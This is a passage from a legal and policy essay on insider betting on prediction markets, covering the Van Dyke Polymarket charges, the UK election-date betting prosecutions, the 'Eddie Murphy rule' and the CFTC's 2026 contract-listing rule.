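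Under these decisions, the most serious charge against Van Dyke has the weakest legal basis. Goldstein and colleagues, all former government lawyers, think the plan for the raid may have had no commercial value, since the army kept it secret to protect national security. Prosecutors could reply that the government spends large sums preparing and protecting such plans, and would have lost aircraft as well as lives if this one had leaked. But health officials also spend money preparing payment rules, and the harm a leak would do does not give the secret a commercial use. Judge Garnett has refused to dismiss the case, so the charge goes to trial, but it could still fail on appeal.

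Prosecutors will have an easier task if they use wire fraud against Spagnuolo, because Google is a business and much of what it sells is based on its search data. The annual list is a less obvious case. Google gives it away, so its lawyers or staff would need to explain what the company gains by keeping it secret until publication. They might say that the surprise brings publicity, which is worth money. The list would then resemble the newspaper column in *Carpenter*, whose value also depended on readers not having seen it. The defence can answer that anybody could also see the choice of NFTs in *Chastain* for free once the company had published it, and that the appeals court would not assume the choice was valuable beforehand.

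What counts is the information's value to its owner, not to the bettor. Spagnuolo's alleged winnings of $1.2 million show what the list was worth on Polymarket, just as the trades in *Blaszczak* showed what the payment rates were worth on the stock market. A prediction market can make almost any secret worth money, including one its owner would never think of selling. The difference between valuable and commercially valuable information therefore matters much more on these markets than it did for shares, whose prices depend mostly on business information.

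The commodities charges do not have this difficulty, because those provisions forbid the misuse of "information" and contain no reference to property. Goldstein and colleagues expect prosecutors to rely on them more for that reason. To do so, prosecutors must win the argument about swaps.

### What the charges treat as the wrong

The charges rest on different accounts of what Van Dyke did wrong. The two charges about government information concern the misuse of a public position or government secrets. Under the commodities fraud charge, the wrong is disloyalty to the source of the information, on the model of insider trading in shares. Under the wire fraud charge, it is something close to embezzlement. The money charge adds no separate wrong, because it depends on a crime that produced the money.

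None of these theories rests on unequal information alone or on harm to the market. Before calling the bets "clear insider trading", Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said that Van Dyke had violated the trust the government had placed in him. The law firm Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) also describes the warning to traders in terms of a duty to keep information confidential. Prosecutors are therefore relying on the breach-of-duty analogy, so a conviction would not threaten the engineer who photographed the bridge.

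The public argument is sometimes looser. According to the Taiwanese report, prosecutors in the Spagnuolo case consider profiting from unpublished business information on a prediction market essentially the same as trading shares on inside information. If Spagnuolo was disloyal, the disloyalty is the same, but the damage may not be, since Google may have lost nothing when somebody learned early which singers people had searched for.

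The CFTC's civil suit seems to treat the other bettors as victims too. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* reports that the suit asks for restitution as well as penalties, the surrender of profits and a permanent trading ban. In the CFTC's first insider case, against the fuel trader Motazedi, restitution went to his employer, which had lost the money. The army lost no money on Polymarket, so restitution here would most naturally go to the people who sold "yes" to Van Dyke. But their losses are not part of what makes his bets an offence.

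The legal conditions also rank the cases differently from the way most people would.

| Bettor | Is the event economic in itself? | Did the secret have commercial value to its owner? | How serious was the alleged betrayal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | arguable | probably not | very serious, because lives depended on secrecy |
| Google engineer | probably not | arguable | moderate, unless Google can show real harm |
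| Bridge clerk | doubtful | depends on the contract | slight, unless the date mattered to the company |

Whether the clerk committed wire fraud could depend on facts he might not know. Suppose his employer was using uncertainty about the reopening date to negotiate a better price from its painters. The schedule would then have commercial value, and his bet might be wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. If the company had already hired the painters and had no other use for the secret, the same bet would probably not be wire fraud.

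## State secrets, public office and cheating at gambling

A government can punish a soldier for betting on a raid without comparing him to a company director. Israel has charged people who allegedly bet on its military plans with security offences and bribery, and Britain has convicted people of cheating for betting on the date of an election. In the United States, one of the charges against Van Dyke comes from a rule that Congress wrote with crop reports in mind. Each of these laws punishes a wrong that people recognised independently of share trading, so each might justify punishment even if every analogy with shares fails.

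### How a bet can give away an operation

In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors indicted an army reservist and a civilian under security and bribery laws. According to Mitts and Ofir, the two allegedly used classified wartime information to make money on Polymarket. Bribery law fits such a case if a soldier supplies a secret for a share of the winnings, because he is selling something he has only through his post. Neither kind of charge requires a court to decide whether a bet on an air strike is a swap, or what duty the defendants owed to the people who bet against them.

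Other cases followed. In August the authorities arrested an air force officer over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. The Yeshiva World's *IAF Major Faces Charges Over Polymarket Wagers On Iran, Yemen Strikes*, citing the broadcaster N12, reported that prosecutors expected to charge a major, who may be the same officer, with breach of trust after a hearing. In a similar case in May, an officer claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling".

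That was presumably an exaggeration, but the danger grows with the number of people who bet. CAFE, a legal-affairs site, warns that officials who tip off their friends could compromise the operations. An enemy could spot the bets before the price moves, because Polymarket's original platform publishes every trade.

Suppose an air-defence commander puts the chance of an attack on any given night at 2 per cent. He has noticed that new accounts place large bets on an attack on 5 per cent of quiet nights, but on 60 per cent of the nights when an attack is coming. If he sees such bets tonight, Bayes' rule gives him a new estimate:

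(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A one-in-five chance is enough reason for the commander to wake the crews and move the aircraft. If nobody bets, his estimate drops below 1 per cent and he can let the crews sleep. These figures are invented, and real trading is noisier. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reports that traders had bet more than $1 billion on military decisions and outcomes on Polymarket in 2026 by the middle of May. A modest bet could easily go unnoticed in that volume, but a patient observer can also use the long record of bets to learn what insiders' bets look like.

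A soldier who bets $200 may therefore do no harm. The case for punishing him, like the case for punishing a drunk driver who gets home safely, is that he risked other people's lives and had no right to. His winnings are a poor measure of that risk, because his bet exposes the plan just as much if bad weather postpones the raid and he loses his stake.

Mitts and Ofir think the Israeli prosecution comes close to the misappropriation theory, because a soldier who bets on classified plans breaches a duty of confidentiality to the state. They want the CFTC to adopt a rule confirming that Rule 180.1 covers such conduct. But the two approaches would differ in some cases. A soldier who emailed his colonel to announce his bet would still have endangered the raid, but he might escape liability under *O'Hagan* because he had not deceived his source.

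Secrecy laws also have a gap, because they mostly forbid people to pass secrets on, and a soldier can bet on a secret without telling anyone. None of the five charges against Van Dyke is for leaking. A legislature could close the gap by making it a crime to risk exposing a military secret by trading on it, with a sentence that depends on how important the secret is.

Such a law would cover the soldier and the two Israelis, but not the Google engineer or the clerk at the construction company, since no one's safety depends on a list of popular singers or the date a bridge reopens. The market matters here because it lets people profit from secrets and makes their trades public. A soldier who wanted to sell a raid plan once had to find a foreign spy and could hardly deny to himself what he was doing, whereas on Polymarket he can think of himself as a gambler. The losses of the people who bet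 against him are not part of what makes his act wrong.

### Hanson's comparison with journalism

Robin Hanson objects that other institutions also tempt people to reveal secrets. In *Treat Info Institutions Alike*, published on Overcoming Bias, he groups prediction markets with gossip, courts, journalism and academia, all of which collect information from many people and pass it on. He argues that anyone who wants to ban officials from betting, in case they give secrets away, should also ban them from talking to reporters or gossiping. In his comment to the CFTC, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that outsiders often have a legitimate interest in exposing what an organisation hides, and that many of the most admired stories in journalism depended on leaks.

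This is a good argument against barring officials from prediction markets altogether. Governments let their staff talk to reporters about many subjects but forbid them to hand over war plans. The same rule for betting would let a soldier bet on football but not on a raid he is planning. The comparison with talking to reporters doesn't help a soldier who bets on the raid, because describing it to a newspaper would also be a crime.

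The comparison is more troubling for secrets that the public ought to know. People often admire an official who leaks evidence of wrongdoing to a reporter, even when the leak is illegal. Hanson can therefore ask why they should not also admire an official who reveals such evidence by betting.

One difference is that a bettor is paid, and he makes the most money where the market is most mistaken, which has little to do with whether the public needs the information. The employees who told Raymond Dirks about the fraud at Equity Funding wanted to expose it, and they chose what to reveal accordingly. A bet also conveys very little. Suppose a worker at the Alder Street bridge learns that the site manager means to skip the load test and open on time. If he buys "yes", the price rises and correctly indicates that the bridge will open by 30 June, but it doesn't warn people against driving on it,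 as a reporter would have.

Editors can also hold a story until the troops are safe, but a trade on a public blockchain is visible at once. A reporter who knows the source can judge whether to believe the story, but anyone watching an anonymous account has to guess whether its owner knows anything.

Hanson could reply that money and self-interest also play a part in journalism, since newspapers profit from leaks and officials leak to damage rivals or earn friendly coverage. But governments take direct payment seriously. In the 2010s, British courts convicted police officers and other officials who had sold stories to newspapers. If the law should treat journalism and betting alike, those convictions are a precedent for punishing people who bet on secrets as well as those who sell them to newspapers.

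Hanson also doubts that a ban would work. He tells the CFTC that half of the price change from a public company's announcement happens before the announcement, and that insider trading causes half of that early change, despite decades of enforcement. Husak would want an answer, since he asks for evidence that a criminal law will achieve its purpose. There is a fairly good answer for military secrets, because a law can help without stopping every bettor. In the air-defence example, suppose that fear of prison cuts the share of real attacks preceded by suspicious bets from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. A commander who sees such bets now raises his estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 4 per cent, and has much less reason to wake anyone.

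### Crop reports and the Eddie Murphy rule

Not every official secret is dangerous to reveal. A government statistician who sees the inflation figure a day early and bets on it puts nobody's life at risk, but he profits personally from information he holds on the public's behalf.

American law recognised this wrong before it had any federal law on insider trading in shares. In 1905 a scandal broke over Edwin Holmes, a statistician at the Department of Agriculture. Prosecutors accused him of leaking cotton crop figures to speculators. In *Haas v. Henkel* (1910), 24 years before Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act, the US Supreme Court let a prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States go ahead. Prosecutors did not have to show that the government had lost money, because the scheme undermined the department's work of publishing impartial figures for everyone at the same time.

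The modern rule takes its nickname from the 1983 comedy *Trading Places*. Two rich brothers arrange to get a secret government report on the orange crop so they can trade orange juice futures. Characters played by Eddie Murphy and Dan Aykroyd intercept it, give the brothers a false report and make a fortune by trading on the real one. In 2010 Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, cited the film when he asked Congress to ban trading on misappropriated government information. Congress did so in the Dodd-Frank Act that year.

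Prosecutors using the main part of the "Eddie Murphy rule" have to show four things:

1. The defendant worked for the federal government.
2. The job gave the defendant information that the government had not made public.
3. The information might affect the price of a commodity or a swap.
4. The defendant used it for personal gain to trade futures, options or swaps.

Related provisions cover officials who pass such information on for personal gain, people who knowingly trade on what those officials tell them, and people who steal it. The STOCK Act of 2012 (Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge) extended the original rule to members of Congress, congressional staff, judges and court employees. The Act also declared that members and their staff owe a duty of trust to Congress, the government and the citizens of the United States.

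The four elements do not include deception, so as the rule is worded, an official who told his superior about the bet could still be guilty. This ground therefore avoids the difficulty that the misappropriation theory faces when the source gives permission.

It also does not depend on share law. Sung Hui Kim explained what was wrong with insider trading in shares by comparing the traders with corrupt officials, and an official who bets is a direct example of the corruption she had in mind. An official who learns the route of a new railway and quietly buys land along it commits much the same wrong without using a financial market. Whether Van Dyke's contracts were swaps has no bearing on whether he abused his position.

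Some abuses of office are too minor to prosecute. Federal ethics rules already forbid employees to use nonpublic information in financial transactions, and an agency can discipline or dismiss someone who breaks them. That is probably enough for an office worker who bets $20 on the wording of a press release. The argument for prosecution is much stronger when the official holds a senior post or the public relies heavily on the information, as it does on inflation figures. Misuse of a public post is plainly the community's business, in Antony Duff's terms, while this was hard to show when the clerk betrayed a construction company.

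An offence based on public office does not cover people who work for private employers, such as the Google engineer, or people close to power who hold no public post, such as political party staff. The federal rule is narrower still. It does not apply to state or city employees, or to an Israeli reservist, who is not an American official.

### The 2026 bills on officials

In January 2026, after the bets on Maduro's capture became public, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act (H.R. 7004). A Senate bill, S. 4188, has the same name. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

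As Mitts and Ofir describe it, the House bill would bar elected federal officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading a prediction-market contract while they possess material nonpublic information about it. Under the Eddie Murphy rule, prosecutors must prove that the official used the information. A ban based on possession is easier to enforce because officials could not defend themselves by arguing that they relied on public reports, an argument Van Dyke's lawyers have suggested he could make. It would also catch some officials who did rely on public reports. That burden is modest, since they can avoid it by not betting on their own work, but the ban would be harder to defend if the penalty were prison.

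A law that names prediction markets would also give clearer warning than a rule about swaps. Even Hanson's demand for equal treatment is not a strong objection, because the law would still let officials bet on matters where they hold no secret information.

Mitts and Ofir doubt that the House bill would have prevented the cases that prompted it. Other statutes already cover American military and national security staff, and some of the people who bet on the strike on Iran may have been foreigners. Suspicious bets on the launch of OpenAI's browser seemed to draw on a company's secrets, and bets on Taylor Swift's engagement on personal ones. This is a fair criticism of the bill as an answer to insider betting in general, but a law against abuse of office can be worth having even if it does nothing about bets like these.

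### Cheating under British law

Section 42 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005 makes it an offence to cheat at gambling or to do anything to help someone else cheat. A person can be guilty without winning or improving their chances of winning. The Act does not define cheating, but says it may include actual or attempted deception or interference in connection with the way gambling is conducted or the event people are betting on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

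The leading account of what "cheating" means comes from a court case about a card game. In 2012 the professional poker player Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million at a London casino playing punto banco, a form of baccarat. The pattern on the backs of the cards was very slightly uneven. His companion, pretending to be superstitious, persuaded the dealer to rotate the most valuable cards so that Ivey could recognise them when they came up again. The casino refused to pay, and Ivey sued.

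The UK Supreme Court ruled against Ivey in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). The trial judge had accepted that Ivey sincerely believed he was playing within the rules, but the Supreme Court held that a person can cheat without being dishonest. Lord Hughes thought it unwise to try to define cheating fully. He described it as normally a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is "objectively improper", judged by the nature of the game and its formal and informal rules. He said it need not involve deceiving anyone, and gave the example of a stable lad who gives the favourite no water for a day and then lets it drink two bucketfuls just before the race.

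Ivey arranged the cards and the stable lad slowed the horse, so both did more than know something. The site manager who skips the load test to win her bet is clearly a cheat in the same sense. The clerk is less clearly one, since he interfered with nothing and lied to nobody.

### The bets on the election date

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced on 22 May 2024 that a general election would take place on 4 July. Most people had expected him to wait until the autumn. Bookmakers had been taking bets on the date. The Gambling Commission, which regulates them, began investigating in June and later charged 15 people with cheating, four of whom have pleaded guilty. Melley (2026) explains in *Ex-UK lawmaker pleads guilty to cheating in election betting scandal* that British lawmakers may bet on elections as long as they don't rely on inside knowledge.

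| Defendant | Position | How the defendant knew the date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Williams | MP and parliamentary aide to Sunak | meetings with Sunak and senior party staff | pleaded guilty in June 2026 and awaits sentence |
| Amy Hind | health service manager who had once worked for the Conservative Party | someone passed her the information | pleaded guilty in June, suspended sentence in October |
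| Anthony Lee | the party's director of campaigning | discussions among senior party staff | pleaded guilty in September, suspended sentence in October |
| Laura Lee | party official and parliamentary candidate | her husband, Anthony Lee, told her | pleaded guilty in September, suspended sentence in October |

The details come from two Gambling Commission announcements, *Two admit General Election betting offences* (2026) and *Two more admit General Election betting offences* (2026), and the sentences from Tupikova's *Three Given Suspended Sentences for UK Election Date Bets* (2026). Offenders with suspended sentences normally stay out of prison unless they reoffend or break the court's conditions. ABC News' *Ex-UK lawmaker pleads guilty to cheating in election betting scandal* reports that prosecutors dropped a charge against Hind's husband of passing her the information. The other ten defendants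 face trials in September 2027 and January 2028.

The British bets were small. Luxon (2026) reports in *Former Montgomeryshire MP pleads guilty in election betting scandal* that Williams staked £100 three days before the announcement. The Lees staked more than £2,000 after a private meeting that Sunak had called, according to Hennessey (2026) in *Tory campaign figure ‘used inside information from Rishi Sunak meeting to bet’*. Van Dyke allegedly made about $410,000, but even allowing for the difference in sums, the gap between two years for cheating and 20 for wire fraud suggests that British and American lawmakers had very different wrongs in mind.

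All the charges came under section 42, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission charges 15 people after probe into general election betting*. None was for abusing a public office. The offence of cheating suits these cases because it does not depend on the defendant's job. Anthony Lee worked for a party, not the state, and Amy Hind's job in the health service had nothing to do with elections.

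The offence also makes tipping simple to prosecute. Lee admitted a second charge, helping someone else to cheat, because he had told his wife the date. Under *Dirks*, American prosecutors would also have had to show that he stood to gain from telling her, though making her a gift of the information would have counted as a gain.

### Whether cheating is unfairness under another name

The four defendants who pleaded guilty accepted that using the date was cheating, so no judge had to explain why it was. If the remaining defendants contest that point, a judge may have to explain it at trial.

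When the Gambling Commission announced the charges, it accused the defendants of using "confidential information" to gain "an unfair advantage in betting markets". The accusation would fit any well-informed bettor, including the retired engineer at the bridge, if the word "confidential" were removed. Without the unfair advantage, only a breach of the party's trust would remain, and the bookmakers would have no complaint.

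Betting customs show that knowing more than the other side is not enough to make a bet cheating. The rules of British racing let an owner back his own horse, though he may know far more about its fitness than anyone in the crowd. Bookmakers and other bettors know this and allow for it in the odds. The rules don't let him bet on the horse to lose, because he could too easily make sure that it does.

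Nevada's gambling law applies a narrower idea of fairness. It treats a bet as cheating if the bettor knows the outcome and that knowledge is "not available to all players". The obvious target is someone who bets on a race that has already finished. This parity rule covers only knowledge of results, so people remain free to profit from better forecasts. It would cover crew members who bet on a reality show taped months before it airs, and anyone who bet on the Nobel Peace Prize after seeing the winner's name. It fits the soldier and the clerk less well, because a raid can fail and a building schedule can slip. It might also cover a spectator in the stands who bets a few seconds ahead of the television pictures, though many gamblers wouldn't consider that cheating.

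Breach of duty doesn't fully explain cheating either. Suppose Sunak had told Williams that he was welcome to bet on the date. Williams would have betrayed nobody's confidence and, under *O'Hagan*, deceived no source. The bookmaker would still say that he had cheated, and Lord Hughes's test might well support that claim, because the test depends on what is proper between the people in the game. The law on cheating can therefore treat the losing bettor as a wronged party, which the misappropriation theory does not. Cheating is also the only one of the three grounds on which the wrong requires a market, because there must be a game to cheat at.

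The idea of cheating is independent in that respect, but something else has to determine which advantages are improper. An exchange can do this by publishing a rule against insiders, and a customer who accepts the rule and then breaks it is a cheat in the ordinary sense, much as Stuart Green describes. Where no rule covers the conduct, a court has to decide afterwards what bettors in that market expected of each other. Ivey used his method in 2012, but no court ruled that it was cheating until 2014. He lost only his winnings, but under section 42 a defendant judged by the same standard could go to prison.

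The offence of cheating could cover more insider bets than offences based on state secrets or public office. It could apply to the clerk, the Google engineer and an announcer who bets on his own words, if the market's rules or customs bar them from betting. It could also apply to the soldier, but convicting him of cheating other gamblers would leave out the worst of what he allegedly did, which was to put a raid at risk.

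British prosecutors could charge insiders on prediction markets with cheating at gambling without relying on any comparison with shares. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Gambling Commission said in February 2026 that it would regulate prediction markets aimed at the public as gambling. The journal also reports that neither Kalshi nor Polymarket serves British customers. In the United States, a state prosecutor who charged an insider with cheating at gambling would first have to defeat the exchanges' argument that their contracts are swaps.

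## Choosing between prosecution, fines, exchange rules and banning the contract

Craig Williams, the former British MP, is awaiting sentence in a criminal court over a £100 bet on the date of an election. His party could have disciplined him instead, and the bookmaker could have closed his account. Douglas Husak accepts a criminal law only if no narrower measure would work as well, so under his test the case for prosecuting insiders depends on how well milder remedies work.

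### Employers' policies

An employer can act before anybody bets. The company repairing the Alder Street bridge could tell the reopening date only to people who need it, and could add a rule to its staff handbook against betting on its projects. Haugh, Holden and Turk recommend on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that employers spell out which information their staff may not use on prediction markets. A policy like this gives the clerk fair warning. It would also help a prosecutor, because an employee who had promised not to bet on secrets could not use Van Dyke's defence that he had promised only not to disclose them.

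If the clerk bets anyway, the company can dismiss him and perhaps sue him for his winnings. That threat is serious for many insiders. Macey and Enriques point out that soldiers and officials can lose a security clearance, and athletes and campaign staff can lose a career, over a bet that might win them a few hundred dollars.

But the company has to find out about the bet first, and it can't see who owns a Polymarket account. Dismissal is a weak threat to someone who is about to leave. Some insiders, like George Santos, aren't using an employer's secret. Policies can also be too broad. A hospital that barred its staff from all event contracts would stop a nurse from betting on football. Haugh, Holden and Turk want employers to protect their secrets without putting everything an employee knows off limits.

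### Exchange rules and discipline

An exchange can see the bets its customers place. About a dozen people in Kalshi's monitoring office search social media and employment records for links between bettors and events, according to ABC News. Kalshi also compares its customers' names with public lists of salaried campaign staff, whom it bars from election contracts. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, says these checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. By the end of May 2026, Kalshi had suspended three candidates for Congress for betting on their own races.

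According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the CFTC's enforcement division issued its February 2026 advisory after an exchange had closed two cases against its members for allegedly trading on material nonpublic information. The advisory warned traders that conduct an exchange had punished under its own rules might also break federal law. It did not create a new offence or specify which breaches of exchange rules also break the law.

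Exchange rules often go further than the law. Levin, Deegan and colleagues note in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (2026) that some venues forbid conduct that neither the CFTC nor the Justice Department may be able to pursue. Kalshi can suspend a candidate for betting on his own race without showing that he lied to anyone, betrayed a confidence or changed his plans. It can also act on weaker evidence than a court would accept. Wrongly losing an account harms an innocent customer, but much less than a wrongful conviction would.

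Discipline by the exchange suits small, ambiguous bets. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small, successful long-shot bets that Katie Zacharia would be the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). A bettor might have heard the name from somebody in the White House or made a lucky guess. It would be hard to justify sending federal agents to find out which, but an exchange can ask the customer and hold back the winnings if its rules allow.

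But an exchange can't search the clerk's phone or make his sister testify about what he told her. A trader it bans can move to another venue. An exchange's power is weakest where trading is anonymous. The new federal rule on traders' identities, which Tupikova describes, applies to exchanges the CFTC supervises, not to offshore wallets.

An exchange also earns the same fee from an insider's trade as from anyone else's. Macey and Enriques still trust exchanges to write most of the rules about who may trade what, with the CFTC checking that they enforce them, because an exchange needs to keep its customers. That argument is less convincing when insiders are never exposed, since customers won't leave over trades they don't know about. Still, both large platforms have referred suspected crimes to the authorities, and one credits its own monitoring with the referrals that led to the 2026 charges.

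### The civil order against George Santos

A regulator can fine people who are not its customers and bar them from every market it supervises. On 31 July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against Santos, who between 12 and 25 February had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The agency found, according to Macey and Enriques, that during those two weeks he posted misleading statements about his plans on social media to move the price in favour of his positions. The order made him give up $17,569.98, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. Kalshi has also banned him, according to Edelstein's *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets* (2026).

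Such posts can be profitable. Suppose a congressman has privately decided to stay at home, and "yes" on his attendance trades at 50 cents. He posts a photograph of the suit he says he will wear, and "yes" rises to 80 cents. He can now buy "no" for 20 cents instead of 50, so he makes 80 cents a contract instead of 50 when he fails to appear.

Santos did not need anyone else's secret to do this, so the misappropriation theory does not cover him. According to the CFTC, he did wrong by misleading the people he was trading with. The parallel in share markets is market manipulation, not insider trading. Macey and Enriques compare cases of this kind with that of Andrew Left, an investor whom a jury convicted in June 2026 of a scheme to manipulate share prices through the media. Prosecutors alleged that he had published recommendations about companies while making trades inconsistent with those recommendations.

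If Santos had posted nothing, the fraud case would have been much weaker. Rule 180.1 does not require a trader to tell counterparties what he knows, and a man who bets that he will stay at home, says nothing about it and then stays at home has not lied. Because Santos settled, no court had to decide whether his control over the outcome would have been enough without the posts.

The order also raises the question of how large a fine must be to deter insider trading. Call a trader's profit *G*, the penalty on top of repaying it *F*, and the chance that the regulator catches him *q*. His expected gain from trading is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*. In Santos's case *F* was almost exactly equal to *G*, so a trader facing the same terms expects to profit if he thinks the chance of being caught is below one half. If the chance were one in ten, the penalty would have to be nine times the profit, or about $158,000,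 to remove the incentive. The trading ban and the publicity add some deterrence, and Santos, a former congressman posting about his own contract, was unusually easy to catch. But a penalty that only matches the profit is too small for bettors who are harder to find.

### The heated sensor

The authorities are investigating whether someone heated the French airport sensor with a hair dryer. If someone did, that person may have known no more about the weather than other bettors, but could raise the reading that the others were trying to forecast.

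Heating a sensor makes it record a temperature that the air never reached, whereas Santos's choice about whether to attend would have determined what really happened. A contract price that correctly predicts the false reading is a worse guide to the weather, so Robin Hanson's defence of insiders, that they make prices more accurate, does not work here. Pilots also use the temperature at an airport to work out how much runway they need, which is a reason to punish tampering even if nobody traded weather contracts.

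The case of the site manager at the bridge is a mixture of the two. Her purchases moved the price towards the true result, because the road did open before the deadline. But it opened without a load test, and drivers could not have learned that from the price.

Control over an outcome can be very hard to detect. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that accomplices could win bets on them. Macey and Enriques explain that one player decides whether a pitch is a ball or a strike, and pitchers miss the strike zone so often that a deliberate miss looks like any other. The person in control may also act openly. When people bet on which words the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange would use on an earnings call, he read out the whole list.

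### Refusing the contract: the model of 1774

Macey and Enriques would stop most of these bets by refusing to list the contracts, on the model of life insurance law. A woman who insures her husband's life is protected against a real loss, while a stranger who insures the same man is only betting and would profit if he died early. In Britain, the Life Assurance Act 1774 makes a policy void if the buyer has no interest in the life insured, whether or not the buyer intends any harm, and limits what a buyer can recover to the value of that interest. American courts developed a similar doctrine, but they let someone who had taken out a genuine policy sell it later to somebody else.

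By the same reasoning, exchanges and the CFTC would presume that a contract should not be allowed if a trader, or someone under a trader's influence, could materially affect its outcome. The presumption would cover contracts on a referee's next call, a candidate's withdrawal, whether a particular word is said on an earnings call, a named flight's delay and a website's failure. It would not cover contracts on a national election or the winner of a team match, because a player who cheats can't know whether someone on the other side is cheating too.

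Exchanges could still list some contracts that one person or a small group controls. Macey and Enriques would allow bets on interest rates, which twelve people at the Federal Reserve decide, because businesses need to hedge against them. They would also tolerate contracts on the winner of a reality show or a magazine's person of the year, where rigging is easier to detect. An exchange could rebut the presumption by keeping certain people out, verifying the result independently or capping the size of bets.

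The comparison with life insurance supports the timing of this remedy better than its scope. The 1774 Act makes a stranger's policy void even if the stranger couldn't possibly hurt anyone. If the law required bettors to have a similar interest in the event, the retired engineer could not bet on the bridge, and very few people could bet on anything. The analogy would then condemn prediction markets themselves, which is the first half of the dilemma. Macey and Enriques avoid this by asking who can influence the event instead of who would suffer from it. Their test is sensible but new, so they have to defend it on its own merits.

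An interest in the event does not guarantee safety either, because a builder who uses the bridge contract to insure against delay can also cause the delay.

A second reason for refusing a contract is that the event itself would be terrible. In 2003 the American government abandoned a plan for a market on events in the Middle East within days of the plan becoming public. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that people might profit from assassinations and attacks, and Senator Tom Daschle said that the market could give someone a reason to commit terrorism. Macey and Enriques would also refuse a contract on a biological attack on Israel, but see no problem with one on a change of regime in Iran. That distinction is harder to defend after Maduro's capture, because a change of regime may depend on a secret raid, and Macey and Enriques want to exclude events that give people a strong incentive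 to disclose secrets.

### Punishing the conduct

Turk, Haugh and Holden would mostly leave the contracts alone and pursue the people who rig the outcomes. Their longer article, as Macey and Enriques describe it, treats manipulating the outcome as a violation in itself and calls for aggressive enforcement after the fact. A prosecutor would need to show only that the site manager held the contracts and changed the event to make them pay, not that she had deceived anybody.

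For the bridge, prosecution looks better than a ban. The café owner can use the contract to hedge, and the public learns something from the engineer's trades. A ban would take both away to stop one person whom the law has good reason to punish anyway. But a prosecutor has to prove why she opened the road, a problem that a ban would avoid. She might say that the mayor was pressing her and that the engineers thought the bridge was sound, and an investigator would struggle to show that she would have waited another day if she had not held 10,000 contracts.

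Banning a contract on whether a chief executive will say "Bitcoin" would be simpler for everyone, including the chief executive, than prosecuting insider trading on it. Hardly anyone would miss the forecast, and it would be absurd to open a criminal investigation over a choice of words.

Exchanges can change a contract's terms or limit positions instead of banning it. The bridge contract could pay only if the road reopens with a signed load-test certificate, so the manager would have to forge one to win. A weather contract could pay on the median reading of five sensors, so heating one would make little difference. A limit of 250 contracts per trader would cut the manager's profit from $4,000 to $100, a small gain for risking her career. But it would also cut the engineer's profit to $100, giving her less reason to spend every morning counting lorries.

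### The CFTC's new listing rule

American exchanges normally list a contract by certifying that it complies with the law, which they have been able to do without asking permission since 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. The Dodd-Frank Act later gave the CFTC power to remove contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 rule seemed to ban all contracts involving these activities outright. In 2024 the agency proposed to confirm that ban and to treat election contracts as gaming, but it withdrew the proposal under new leadership in February 2026.

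In June 2026 the CFTC (2026) proposed to judge contracts case by case, or in groups of similar ones. A contract would "involve" one of the listed activities only if the payout depends on something that happens in the activity. A bet on an air strike would involve war, but a bet on the oil price during a war would not. Sport would count as gaming, but elections and awards would not.

The proposal would count several things against a contract, including a particular risk that someone could manipulate it or that insiders would exploit secret information. The agency would very likely reject contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. It would allow most bets on the result of a match, but would probably reject contracts on a player's injury, a referee's decision, a single pitch, a fight, or any game below college level. Macey and Enriques want something close to this, but they object to counting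 inside information separately, because they think a market that exists to gather information shouldn't lose a contract because some people have it. They would make an exception if the trader also controls the outcome or if disclosure would do extraordinary harm, and a soldier's knowledge of a raid would surely qualify.

The commission approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that the rule keeps the narrow meaning of "involve" and the individual review, and that it takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. It will therefore take effect in February 2027 at the earliest.

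The special power does not cover many of the contracts that insiders have used, because attending a speech, withdrawing from an election, compiling a list of popular searches and awarding a peace prize are neither war nor gaming. For such contracts, the CFTC has to rely on exchanges' separate duty to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Macey and Enriques think the two powers together are sufficient, which may be true if the agency is willing to overrule exchanges that certify their own contracts as safe. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, agreed in its comments on the proposal that exchanges should not offer contracts on whether a named person will say a particular word, and based this on the agency's own reasoning about manipulation.

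The statute also has an odd gap when a party to the contract can control the event. The special power covers contracts on "excluded commodities", and the definition of that term includes events only if they are beyond the parties' control. On a literal reading, the bridge contract would meet this condition when the engineer trades with a stranger but not when the site manager does. Congress wrote the definition in 2000 for swaps that companies negotiated privately, where it is clear who the parties are, and it works badly for a contract that thousands of people trade.

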